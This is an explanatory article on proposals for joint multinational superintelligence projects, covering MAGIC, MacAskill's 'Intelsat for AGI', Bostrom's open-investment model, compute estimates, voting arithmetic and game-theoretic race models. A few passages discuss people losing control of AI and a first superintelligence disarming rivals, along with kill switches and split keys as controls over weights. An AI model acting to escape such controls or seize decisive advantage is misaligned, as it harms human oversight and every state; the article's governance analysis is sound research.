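# Joint multinational superintelligence projects and why partial participation leaves an arms race in place

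## What a joint superintelligence project is and who could build one

A joint superintelligence project would be a programme in which several governments together fund and oversee the development of artificial intelligence far more capable than people. No such project exists, but researchers and officials have proposed versions of the idea since at least 2023. They hope that countries too small to build the most advanced AI alone could build it together, or that countries large enough to build it alone could stop racing one another. Supporters usually point to CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded by treaty in the 1950s, or to Airbus, the aircraft maker that grew out of a European industrial partnership.

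### The basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people do, so the same system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its patents and design its next product. Definitions differ slightly, and RAND Europe (2025) requires only that a system match or exceed humans at most such work. *Superintelligence* (ASI) is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work. Chess programs already beat every human player by a wide margin, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in weapons design, persuasion and AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

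Many expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because an AGI could do AI research itself and each improved system could help build the next. This loop is usually called an "intelligence explosion". It may be slow or not happen at all. Sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production, as Rendall and colleagues note. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts of AGI's arrival have since moved earlier, and a few writers maintain that it is already here.

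*Compute* means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the processing power those chips supply. The largest AI data centre in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI.

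Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, the *model weights*, which encode everything the model has learned (RAND, *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, 2026). Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $480 million to train, according to an Epoch AI estimate used in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Someone who stole the weights would still need chips to run the model but would not have to pay to train it.

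A *decisive advantage* is a superiority large enough to let one state impose its will on all others. For example, if one country's AI could locate every rival missile submarine and mobile launcher at once, its rivals' nuclear weapons would no longer deter it. Whether AI could ever do this is an open question. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such attempts even by a superintelligence, and that others think espionage would soon wipe out any lead. But Rendall and colleagues add that even a groundless fear of such an advantage could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

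In a *security dilemma*, what one state does for its own safety makes its rivals feel less safe, so they respond in kind. For example, a government might build a huge data centre to find and patch holes in the software that runs its power grid. A rival might see that the data centre could also find holes in other countries' grids, and build a bigger one.

### Why governments might pool development

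Cost is the most obvious reason. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of the leading chip cluster will rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They warn that their method is unreliable, and other forecasts are higher. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) extend the trend to 2030 and project a single machine with two million chips, a hardware cost of $200 billion and a power demand of 9 gigawatts. These figures are for single runs and clusters, but a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for many runs and for failed experiments.

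Countries can save money by training a model together. Training a given model costs the same whether it will serve ten million people or three hundred million, so twenty countries can share one bill instead of each paying it in full. The cost of running the model grows with the number of people who use it, so each country can pay for its own users.

Talent is also scarce. Meta had plenty of compute and data but still struggled to reach the frontier, which Abecassis and colleagues attribute partly to its lack of a critical mass of leading researchers. They calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and they think a joint project with good salaries and an inspiring purpose could bring many of them home. The figure is a weak guide to how many would join, because it includes people who emigrated long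 ago. A French-born researcher who has worked in California for fifteen years, for example, may not want to move.

Governments also fear domination by whichever country builds superintelligence first. Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between dependency and weakness for states that cannot build frontier AI. If such a state buys American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy its data, change the terms or cut it off, but if it doesn't buy them, it may fall behind in productivity, science and arms. A share in a joint project would let it avoid both risks. A joint project might also be more legitimate, since more than one government would oversee a technology that affects everyone, and members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold it from the rest of the world.

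Finally, a joint project might end the race to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues warn that striving to reach AGI first invites a race to the bottom on safety. A developer who spends six months testing a system gives a rival six months to gain ground, so each has a reason to test less than it would if it were alone. They think the worst outcome is that people lose control of the AI altogether and nobody wins. Official advice in the United States already uses the language of racing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. If the competing developers merged their efforts, they could spend the six months on testing without losing ground to each other.

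A joint project needs wider membership to end a race than to serve its other purposes. Four countries can share costs or bring researchers together without a fifth, but they cannot end the race while the fifth is still trying to build superintelligence on its own.

### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Much of the discussion of joint projects uses the name "CERN for AI". CERN is an attractive model because, as the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House recalls, its members pooled money and expertise to build accelerators on a scale that no single country could have reached. But the name now covers bodies that would do very different things. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts the many overlapping and competing descriptions into five concepts. It proposes comparing them using Porter's five forces, a business-strategy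 method that looks at an organisation's rivals, possible new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and customers.

That method is meant to show which concept would deliver the most value. Anyone interested in the race needs a cruder distinction between bodies that would train frontier systems themselves and bodies that would study, check or distribute systems that others train.

Several of the best-known proposals call for building advanced AI jointly. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage argues for merging frontier AI efforts into one highly secure, safe and transparent civilian project. In *CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes a European institution, arguing that large general-purpose models now cost more than any single European government or company can invest. The proposal takes up a promise by Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the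 European Commission, to "pool all of our resources". Public AI (2025) proposes an "Airbus for AI", a public-private international frontier laboratory for Europe and other middle powers (states with real AI talent, money or chip industries that cannot sustain frontier development alone).

Other proposals under the same name would not build AI at all. The CERN-like body for AI safety that Chatham House describes would examine companies' models and depend on the companies for access. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, once spoke of a future "CERN for AGI", and the post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* quotes him to show that he meant coordination on safety research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) gives separate functions separate names. Its AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together to work on safety, while its Frontier AI Collaborative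 would promote access to cutting-edge AI. The Collaborative is harder to classify, because a body can provide access by licensing a model or by training one.

A safety laboratory could do a great deal of good without ending the race, because the competing companies and states would keep training models. A joint project could replace the race only if it built superintelligence itself and its members worked through it instead of competing with one another. European initiatives have so far been more modest than the CERN name suggests. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece in Science|Business, criticizes the Commission's initiatives for falling far short of the treaty commitment made by CERN's twelve founding countries.

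### Three possible memberships

A joint project that builds could have three quite different sets of members.

A joint project could include every major player, meaning every state that could reach the frontier alone or catch up soon enough to affect the leader's decisions. Today that means at least the United States and China. This would leave out no state capable of racing, but it would require two governments that each fear domination by the other to trust the same institution with the model's weights.

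A joint superintelligence project could be a bloc led by the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes such a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. China would be the *outsider*, a state that is not a member.

A joint project could also be a bloc without the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues want such a bloc so that its members, which they call "bridge powers", can have frontier AI of their own. The two countries outside the bloc would both start ahead of it.

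The American-led bloc and the middle-power bloc are both cases of *partial participation*, which means a joint project that at least one major player has not joined.

### Who could build one today

Compute is the easiest ingredient to count, although nobody counts it accurately. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would give about the same processing power. The H100 is made by Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds the equivalent of around five million H100s, most of it in chips Google designed itself.

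Using Epoch AI's data, Abecassis and colleagues report that in October 2025 the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) had a combined 79,000. Epoch AI has since published estimates based on different evidence.

| What the estimate measures | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
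| Known clusters of AI chips, in H100-equivalents (Abecassis and colleagues) | October 2025 | 1,079,000 | 231,000 |
| Where AI compute has ended up since 2022, from customs and production data (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Who owns the leading AI chips (Epoch AI) | end of 2025 | over 70%, counting five companies only | just over 5% |

The October 2025 counts are useful for comparing countries but not for estimating total computing power. They add up to about 1.4 million, while The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that Epoch AI's sales data put the world's stock above 15 million H100-equivalents. The clusters that Epoch AI could identify therefore held less than a tenth of the computing power that chip makers had sold.

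China's figure is probably the least complete. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats cluster data of this kind for China as a lower bound, because they cover only verified systems. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's compute. That share would put China's total near two million, almost nine times the October 2025 count. The 5% ownership estimate excludes smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

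These numbers also go out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of two million H100s, more than Abecassis and colleagues had counted a year earlier in the United States, China and the rest of the G7 combined.

The ranking still holds on every measure. Using the October 2025 counts as a rough guide to proportions, an American-led bloc that included the whole G7 would have had about five times China's compute. The G7 without the United States would have had about a third of China's and a fourteenth of America's. A middle-power bloc could also draw on countries outside the G7, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. But those plans depend on chips sold mostly by American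 companies, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all the leading ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Most of America's compute belongs to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, so the US government would have to persuade or compel those companies before it could commit the compute to a joint project.

Compute alone does not determine who can build advanced AI. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came close to the frontier while spending far less than the leaders, through better design and a narrower focus. This is encouraging for a bloc of middle powers, but it should worry a bloc that hopes to leave China behind, because a country with a tenth of the world's compute may still be a close competitor.

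Abecassis and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI states" for countries that can develop, deploy and keep advancing frontier models on their own, and they apply it to the United States and China. If a joint project leaves out either country, that country can keep developing frontier models without it.

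## What the main proposals would pool and what they offer outsiders

Four clauses in a proposal for a joint project largely determine how the project would deal with a major power outside it.

The terms of membership matter because a project open to every country can still leave out a major power if that country's government would never accept them. It also matters whether a proposal bans rival projects, and whom the ban binds. CERN has no such ban and doesn't need one, because an accelerator elsewhere doesn't threaten its members. A joint superintelligence project without a ban would be one more competitor. Even a project with a ban could bind only its own members, since a treaty does not apply to a state that has not signed it.

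Voting rules matter to outside states as well as members, because a government considering closing its own AI programme and joining will want to know whether it could ever win or block a vote. What non-members gain or lose also matters, because the project cannot order them to stop their own programmes and so has to make stopping worthwhile or continuing difficult.

### MAGIC

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single high-security institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stop immediately.

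Hausenloy and colleagues suggest enforcing the ban by limiting compute. No training run outside MAGIC could use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetical steps used to train a model. Governments that signed would order cloud-computing companies, which supply almost all AI developers, to refuse larger jobs. The companies already track the size of training runs for their own purposes, so no signatory would need new monitoring at home. Later, members would keep a directory of AI chips and stop exporting chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to any country that had not signed or had broken the rules. The compute limit would have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute.

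Hausenloy and colleagues would let every country join the project. They imagine the United States and China championing it with an initial coalition, and they suggest Singapore as a site partly because it has good relations with both. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines and later including the economic gains from general-purpose AI. The proposal covers security clearances and the selection of researchers in some detail, but it says much less about how members would make decisions. For example, it gives no rule for what happens if the United States thinks a new system is safe enough to build on and China does not.

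Hausenloy and colleagues also say that they do not address political feasibility or the laws that the ban would require. They do suggest that it could start with the United States and a few other countries that together oversee most advanced AI development. Each would adopt a moratorium at home, and a treaty would grow out of these. A country that refused to sign would get no AI chips from members and no share of the benefits. But they do not discuss what members would do if that country already had enough chips, or could make its own, and kept training AI.

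This gap is a bigger problem for MAGIC than for a faster project. MAGIC's researchers would first try to match existing AI with systems they could prove safe, and they would stop if they could not. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that the safer designs they have in mind "cannot compete with black box systems" that have more compute. Black box systems are those whose inner workings nobody can read, and they include today's leading models. An outsider that ignored the ban and trained ordinary models could therefore overtake MAGIC, perhaps quite soon.

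*Taking control* (2023) pairs the same consortium with a worldwide cap on compute, which is meant to keep MAGIC out of a race. If every country able to race kept to the cap, the race would be over whether or not MAGIC existed. MAGIC would still give countries something in return for stopping and a place where the research could continue. But the proposal restrains a country outside MAGIC only as far as the cap does.

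### Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sets out a much more concrete plan, including a draft treaty in plain English. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the American-led consortium that built the first global satellite communications network in the 1960s.

The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because the chip industry depends on all four. MacAskill concedes that such a small group is unjust to most of the world's population, but he thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

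MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list, despite TSMC's importance to the chip industry, to improve the chances that China will join. Taiwan could still invest as "Chinese Taipei", its name at the World Trade Organization. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the plan, suggests that Taiwan might get its equity at a reduced price in exchange for providing chip factories. China would not be a founder either, because MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse. China could join later by buying equity and accepting the rules, as could the European Union or a very large company.

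Members would need the project's approval to train models above 10^27 FLOP, and the training would be overseen to make sure the models could not do much of the work of AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill wants the project to be far enough ahead that it can slow down at dangerous moments, and he thinks being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable.

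MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so a run ten times larger would cost $10 trillion. He admits that even $1 trillion might be politically difficult. On the much lower projection by Pilz and colleagues, the hardware for a machine ten times larger than the biggest of 2030 would still cost about $2 trillion. MacAskill acknowledges that spending this much would bring AGI sooner, but he would gladly accept that if the spending gave the developers more control over when to stop and start.

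Many of the plan's safeguards are meant to protect the other founders from the United States. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches that could shut the centres down. They could use the switches if, for example, the US government took over the data centres once the project had built AGI. MacAskill does not say whether a single founder, such as New Zealand, could halt the whole project alone. The Forethought newsletter concedes that the United States might not accept kill switches at all and offers a milder variant, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

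The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder part of the key, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The Forethought newsletter mentions Shamir's secret sharing as one method. With nine founders, the project would hide the key as one point on a curve that takes six points to determine, and give each founder a different point. Any six founders could reconstruct the curve and find the key, but five would learn nothing about it. The six would not have to include the United States, so the other founders could in principle unlock the weights against its wishes.

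MacAskill proposes this only if it is technically feasible. Its weakness is that the chips running a model usually need its weights in usable form, so a country that seized a working data centre might get them without needing a key from anyone else. The other founders would then have to use the kill switches in time. Strong security would also make it harder for non-members to steal the weights, but neither the switches nor the split key would stop a state from building its own model.

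### Who would win the votes

Votes in the project would be based on equity. The United States would hold 52% and the eight other founders 15% between them. Other members could buy 23% in stages, and the remaining 10% would go to countries "in good standing", half split equally and half in proportion to population. Companies could buy equity but not vote with it.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the plan gives other countries real influence over only a few decisions so that it is more feasible and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

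A few major decisions would need both two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what values and limits to build into it.

If all shares are voted, the United States needs another 14.67 points on top of its 52% to reach two-thirds. The eight other founders hold 15%, so all nine voting together would have 67%, a third of a point more than they need. MacAskill does not say how the eight would divide their 15%, but if they did so equally, each would have just under 1.9%. If one of them then voted no, the founders would have about 65% in favor and would need another point and a half from other countries.

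The founders' condition counts countries instead of shares. Two-thirds of nine is six, so the United States would need five other founders on its side, and any four founders could block a major decision. Without this condition, the United States could get the 14.67 points it lacks from non-founders. If two or three Gulf states had bought most of the equity on sale, for instance, the United States could win with their votes and ignore Britain, Germany and Japan.

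Excluding non-voting equity from the total changes the calculation, as the table shows. At the start, nobody would have bought any of the 23%, and companies might later own a lot of it. MacAskill also does not say clearly whether non-members could vote with the equity they receive for good standing.

| Equity that votes | Share of all equity | US share of votes | Nine founders' share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
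| All of it | 100% | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90% | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All except the 23% on sale | 77% | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| The founders' equity only | 67% | 77.6% | 100% |

While the 23% is unsold or held by companies, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes, and only the founders' condition would prevent it from making major decisions alone. If the rules instead required two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting equity, then at the start any founder holding more than a third of a percentage point could block a major decision unless countries in good standing helped make up the difference.

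The founders' condition appears in MacAskill's description of the plan but not in his draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the vote. If only voting shares counted, the United States could start with enough votes to make every decision alone, including amending the treaty. The omission may be a slip, and MacAskill calls the draft's specifics almost certainly off-base, but a government thinking of joining would want it fixed. In the original Intelsat, the United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and important decisions needed at least 8.5 more percentage points from other members, and usually 12.5, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

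### What a country outside would get

Under the draft treaty, a country that stayed out of Intelsat for AGI could still be in good standing if it had not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members and could show that it had not tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission. In return, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, some equity, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and it could trade in AI products. It would not get the right to buy frontier chips, which the draft treaty lists as a benefit of membership.

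A country that kept training frontier models would lose all of this, and members would shut it out of AI-related trade. MacAskill also wants chip suppliers outside the project to promise not to sell to such countries, and mentions China and Russia as possible targets. He wants the rewards for good standing to be large enough that outsiders have less reason to steal model weights, cut corners on safety or risk a war.

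China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would receive about 0.9% of the equity if every country were in good standing, which is not much in return for giving up frontier AI. It could buy more by joining, but even if it bought all of the 23% on sale, it would have less than a quarter of the votes when all equity votes, and it would need over a third to block a major decision by itself.

The promise about sovereignty might be worth more to a rival than the money. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives an admittedly speculative list of what the first project to develop superintelligence might be able to do, which includes disarming every other military power without bloodshed and preventing anyone else from developing superintelligence. A nuclear-armed state would want a guarantee against that, but a project able to do these things would also be able to break its promise not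 to do them.

The good standing that comes with the promise is not secure either. Under the draft treaty, whether a country is in good standing is a major decision for the members, and in some circumstances the United States could revoke that status alone. A rival that stopped its own AI programme in return for good standing would be relying heavily on American goodwill.

MacAskill acknowledges that, compared with a global project led by the United Nations, his proposed coalition of democracies is less likely to include China, "which could lead to racing or conflict". He still prefers the coalition because he thinks it is more feasible, would make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and is less likely to get stuck in the Security Council.

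He also thinks most of the gains from an international project come from a monopoly on AGI development and protection against the leading country becoming a dictatorship. A project that left China racing would have no monopoly, unless China was so far behind that it hardly mattered. The very large training runs are meant to give the project that kind of lead.

MacAskill is tentative about all of this. He worries that an international project would make worse decisions than well-regulated companies and would concentrate power in fewer hands. Forethought says most of the series is work in progress that it does not currently plan to pursue.

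### Shares instead of a treaty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that governments need a new organisation to share control of AGI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggests that one or more ordinary companies should build it while people and governments worldwide buy shares. Governments would not have to fund or oversee the work together, so the proposal is more an alternative to a joint project than a version of one.

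In one version, a single publicly traded company, which Bostrom calls AGI Corp, would be based in the United States. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could invest, with any one country limited to perhaps 20%. The US government would still regulate the company, but would promise not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

Some of the company's data centres would be abroad, and a group of countries might hold keys that keep the American ones running. Each country would regularly send a signal, and the data centres would shut down if too few signals arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, for example, any six could shut them down by withholding their signals, but no country could do so alone. This is clearer than MacAskill's proposal for kill switches, which leaves open whether several parties would have to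 act together.

Bostrom gives three main reasons for the model. Courts and investors have long experience with property rights, so he expects these to hold up better under pressure than new rules written for AGI. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a personal interest in leaving the company alone, and would give rival states an alternative to hostility. Finally, the model could start right away because it is already close to how the industry works, whereas a treaty organisation might take years to set up and would need a lot of public money.

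Bostrom also argues that open investment is fairer to the rest of the world than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so if they shared a national project equally and nobody else had a stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 minus 0.042). He puts the figure for worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is still very unequal but slightly less so.

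The comparison is more convincing for profits than for control, because shares in AGI Corp would not all have the same voting power. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares have one vote each, class B ten and class C a thousand. Anyone in the world might be able to buy class A, but classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and key parties could receive class C as founders' shares. If 90% of the shares were class A, 9% class B and 1% class C, class C would have about 85% of the votes, and a foreign government with a fifth of the class A shares would have about 1.5%.

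Bostrom thinks that, at present, open investment in AGI Corp might make rivals' own projects somewhat smaller or less urgent but would not persuade them to give up. A rival such as China might pursue its own AGI project even if it owned a lot of the company and trusted the United States to respect its property. The US government could still forbid the company to sell its best systems abroad, so China would share in the profits but might not have the technology.

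Bostrom answers this objection by arguing that the alternatives have the same problem. A "CERN for AGI" or an "Intelsat for AGI" would not by itself prevent competing projects, and he doubts that any version now feasible would be large enough to have a commanding lead. To prevent them, it would need a binding agreement among all the states capable of building AGI. He suggests that if such an agreement ever became politically possible, it might also be possible for the same states to stand aside for AGI Corp.

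He grants that this might be wrong, because China might be willing to shut down its own programme for an intergovernmental project but not for an American company, even one it could invest in on equal terms. This is a serious point in favour of joint projects. If ending the race requires China to stop, an arrangement China would accept is worth more than one Americans could set up quickly.

### A project that plans for a rival

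None of these plans gives much guidance on what the project should do if an outsider gets close to AGI anyway. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the question more attention, but for a project belonging to the US government alone. That project would have a separate division to track the progress of adversaries, chiefly China, and to plan for crises. An Intelsat for AGI that left China out would face the same rival and could use a similar division.

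The division would track China's progress using sources such as electricity-grid data on its data centres' power use and estimates of how many chips smugglers are getting past export controls. It would also prepare detailed emergency plans in case China is about to reach AGI first, a foreign state steals the model weights, or a nuclear-armed adversary threatens to attack because it fears that the project is close to a decisive advantage. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a plan in case the United States has to pause because its own AI has become too dangerous. Under that plan, the United States would tell China that it had paused, ideally provide evidence of the danger, and start working towards a non-proliferation treaty.

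Hastings-Woodhouse is just as concerned that the United States might believe in a race that is not happening, or overestimate how close it is. Several Manhattan Project scientists later came to think that exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. DeepSeek's R1 model caused similar alarm in January 2025, although later analysis suggested that its performance could have been predicted from existing trends. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore keep the division strictly separate from the teams building AGI, which might otherwise exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster.

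## How one major outsider restores the pressure to race

If the United States merged its AI programme with those of Britain, Japan and Germany, the four countries would no longer have to race one another. But China would still be training frontier systems, and the merged project would have to decide how long it could spend on safety while China continued. The argument that China's absence would restore the pressure to race has five steps, and each depends on a premise that may be false.

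### Five steps back to a race

Members of the bloc fear that if the outsider builds superintelligence first, it could gain a decisive advantage over them, and that they couldn't repair the damage by catching up. If building a second superintelligence six months later would restore the balance, they would have much less reason to hurry.

Members also cannot tell how far the outsider has got. They can photograph its data centres and estimate their power use, but satellite images don't show whether it has found a better training method. The argument depends on the assumption that governments in doubt will plan for a rival closer to superintelligence than their best guess, as some Manhattan Project scientists later thought they had done with Germany.

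Suppose the bloc thinks it is twelve months ahead but might be only six. Six months of testing would use up half of its expected lead, or all of its lead if the lower figure is right. This assumes that safety work takes time and that the outsider keeps advancing while the bloc tests. But an outsider that gets most of its ideas by copying the leader, for instance, would slow down when the leader did.

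The outsider watches its main rival acquire other countries' chips, money and researchers. It can't easily tell whether the joint project is meant to go slowly or to dominate, so it speeds up. This happens only if the outsider sees the merger as a threat and can still go faster, for example by using unspent money or skipping tests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that racing can be self-fulfilling in this way, because a state that races convinces its rivals that they have to race too.

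Finally, the members might cut their testing from six months to three if they estimate that the outsider has narrowed the gap to nine months, or to three on a pessimistic estimate. This assumes that they respond by cutting safety, but they could instead spend more money, restrict the outsider's supply of chips or offer it a deal. If the bloc does speed up, the outsider may notice and respond in turn.

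Pressure to race can arise even if nobody wants a race, and its strength depends on how bad it is to lose, how large the lead is and what each side knows. Game theorists have built models that make assumptions about these factors explicit. The models below describe separate players rather than a bloc facing an outsider, so applying them here takes some interpretation.

### A race in which nobody knows who is ahead

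*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

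A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e is *enmity*, or how much worse a rival's safe success is for the team than its own. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Taking every precaution lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 1, the best possible team taking every precaution would only tie with the worst possible team taking none. If μ is 4, skipping every precaution makes up only one of the four points between the worst possible team and the best.

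Armstrong and colleagues first suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. They think this is close to reality, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build.

Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning would rise by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the expected gain from the cut is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. No team has a reason to change its safety level when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

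s = μ/(ne),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams rises because a team with many rivals probably won't win, so its own recklessness probably won't be what causes a disaster.

With three players, such as the United States, China and a group of middle powers, and with μ and e set to 1, each player chooses a safety level of 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 67%. If the United States and the middle powers merge, the two remaining players each choose 1/2, and the risk falls to 50%. If China then joined, the merged project would have no rival and no reason to skip precautions, so the risk would fall to zero. The partial merger therefore removes 17 percentage points of risk, and adding China would remove the other 50.

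The result is very different if enmity is only 0.5, so that a rival's safe success is worth half as much as one's own. The risk is then 33% with three players, and merging them into two cuts it to zero. A joint project that left China out would therefore reduce the risk as much as one that included it. With two players, the risk is zero whenever enmity is no more than half of μ.

But a merger might change how much the two sides fear each other. Armstrong and colleagues recommend joint projects partly to reduce enmity, and a joint project might do that among its members while making the outsider more hostile. The risk in the formula depends on the number of players, n, times enmity, e. Going from three players to two cuts n by a third, so a 50% rise in enmity would cancel the benefit. If the merger raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk would stay at 33%, and if it raised enmity to 1, the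 risk would rise to 50%.

### When the players can see one another

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable team always wins, but the team behind it limits how careful it can be.

For example, suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, enmity is 1, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The runner-up could win by dropping its own safety just below 0.3, which would give it a payoff of almost 0.3, whereas losing would give it nothing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety until overtaking it is no longer worthwhile. This happens at 0.2, where the runner-up would have to abandon safety altogether to catch up. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster in this example is 80%, and it would be 60% if enmity were 0.5.

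In this version, a merger lowers the risk only if it widens the gap to the nearest outsider. If the United States has a capability of 0.9, China 0.7 and the middle powers 0.3, with enmity at 1, the United States leads China by 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If the middle powers join the United States but add nothing to its capability, neither figure changes. If they raise the bloc's capability to 1.0, the lead grows to 0.3 and the risk falls to 70%. If the United States and China merged instead, the middle powers would be the nearest outsider. They would be 0.6 behind even if the merged project were no more capable than the American one, and the risk would be 40%.

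A merger could also increase the risk. If the middle powers built a joint project without the United States and it had a capability of 0.8, they would overtake China and be only 0.1 behind the United States, and the risk would rise to 90%.

These examples use fixed capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk when capabilities are random, including when each team knows only its own. The table applies their formulas to a merger that reduces three teams to two, with μ = 1.

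| What each player knows | Enmity | Risk with three players | Risk with two players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 67% | 50% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 75% | 67% |
| Its own capability | 0.5 | 63% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 75% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.5 | 53% | 42% |

The fall to zero therefore depends on governments knowing nothing about how good any AI programme is, including their own. In practice, they know at least roughly how good their own programmes are, and under that assumption the same merger lowers the risk by only about 7 percentage points.

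When players know only their own capability, a merger can raise the risk. This is because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing. With μ = 4 and enmity at 0.5, merging three players into two raises the risk from about 3% to about 5%. Both figures are low, though, and a merger always lowers the risk when μ is small.

Ignorance makes the players safer in this model but makes them hurry in the five-step argument, because the model's players don't assume the worst about what they can't see. The model also averages over close and lopsided races. A leader takes every precaution when it can see that its rival is far behind, but very few when it can see that its rival is just behind.

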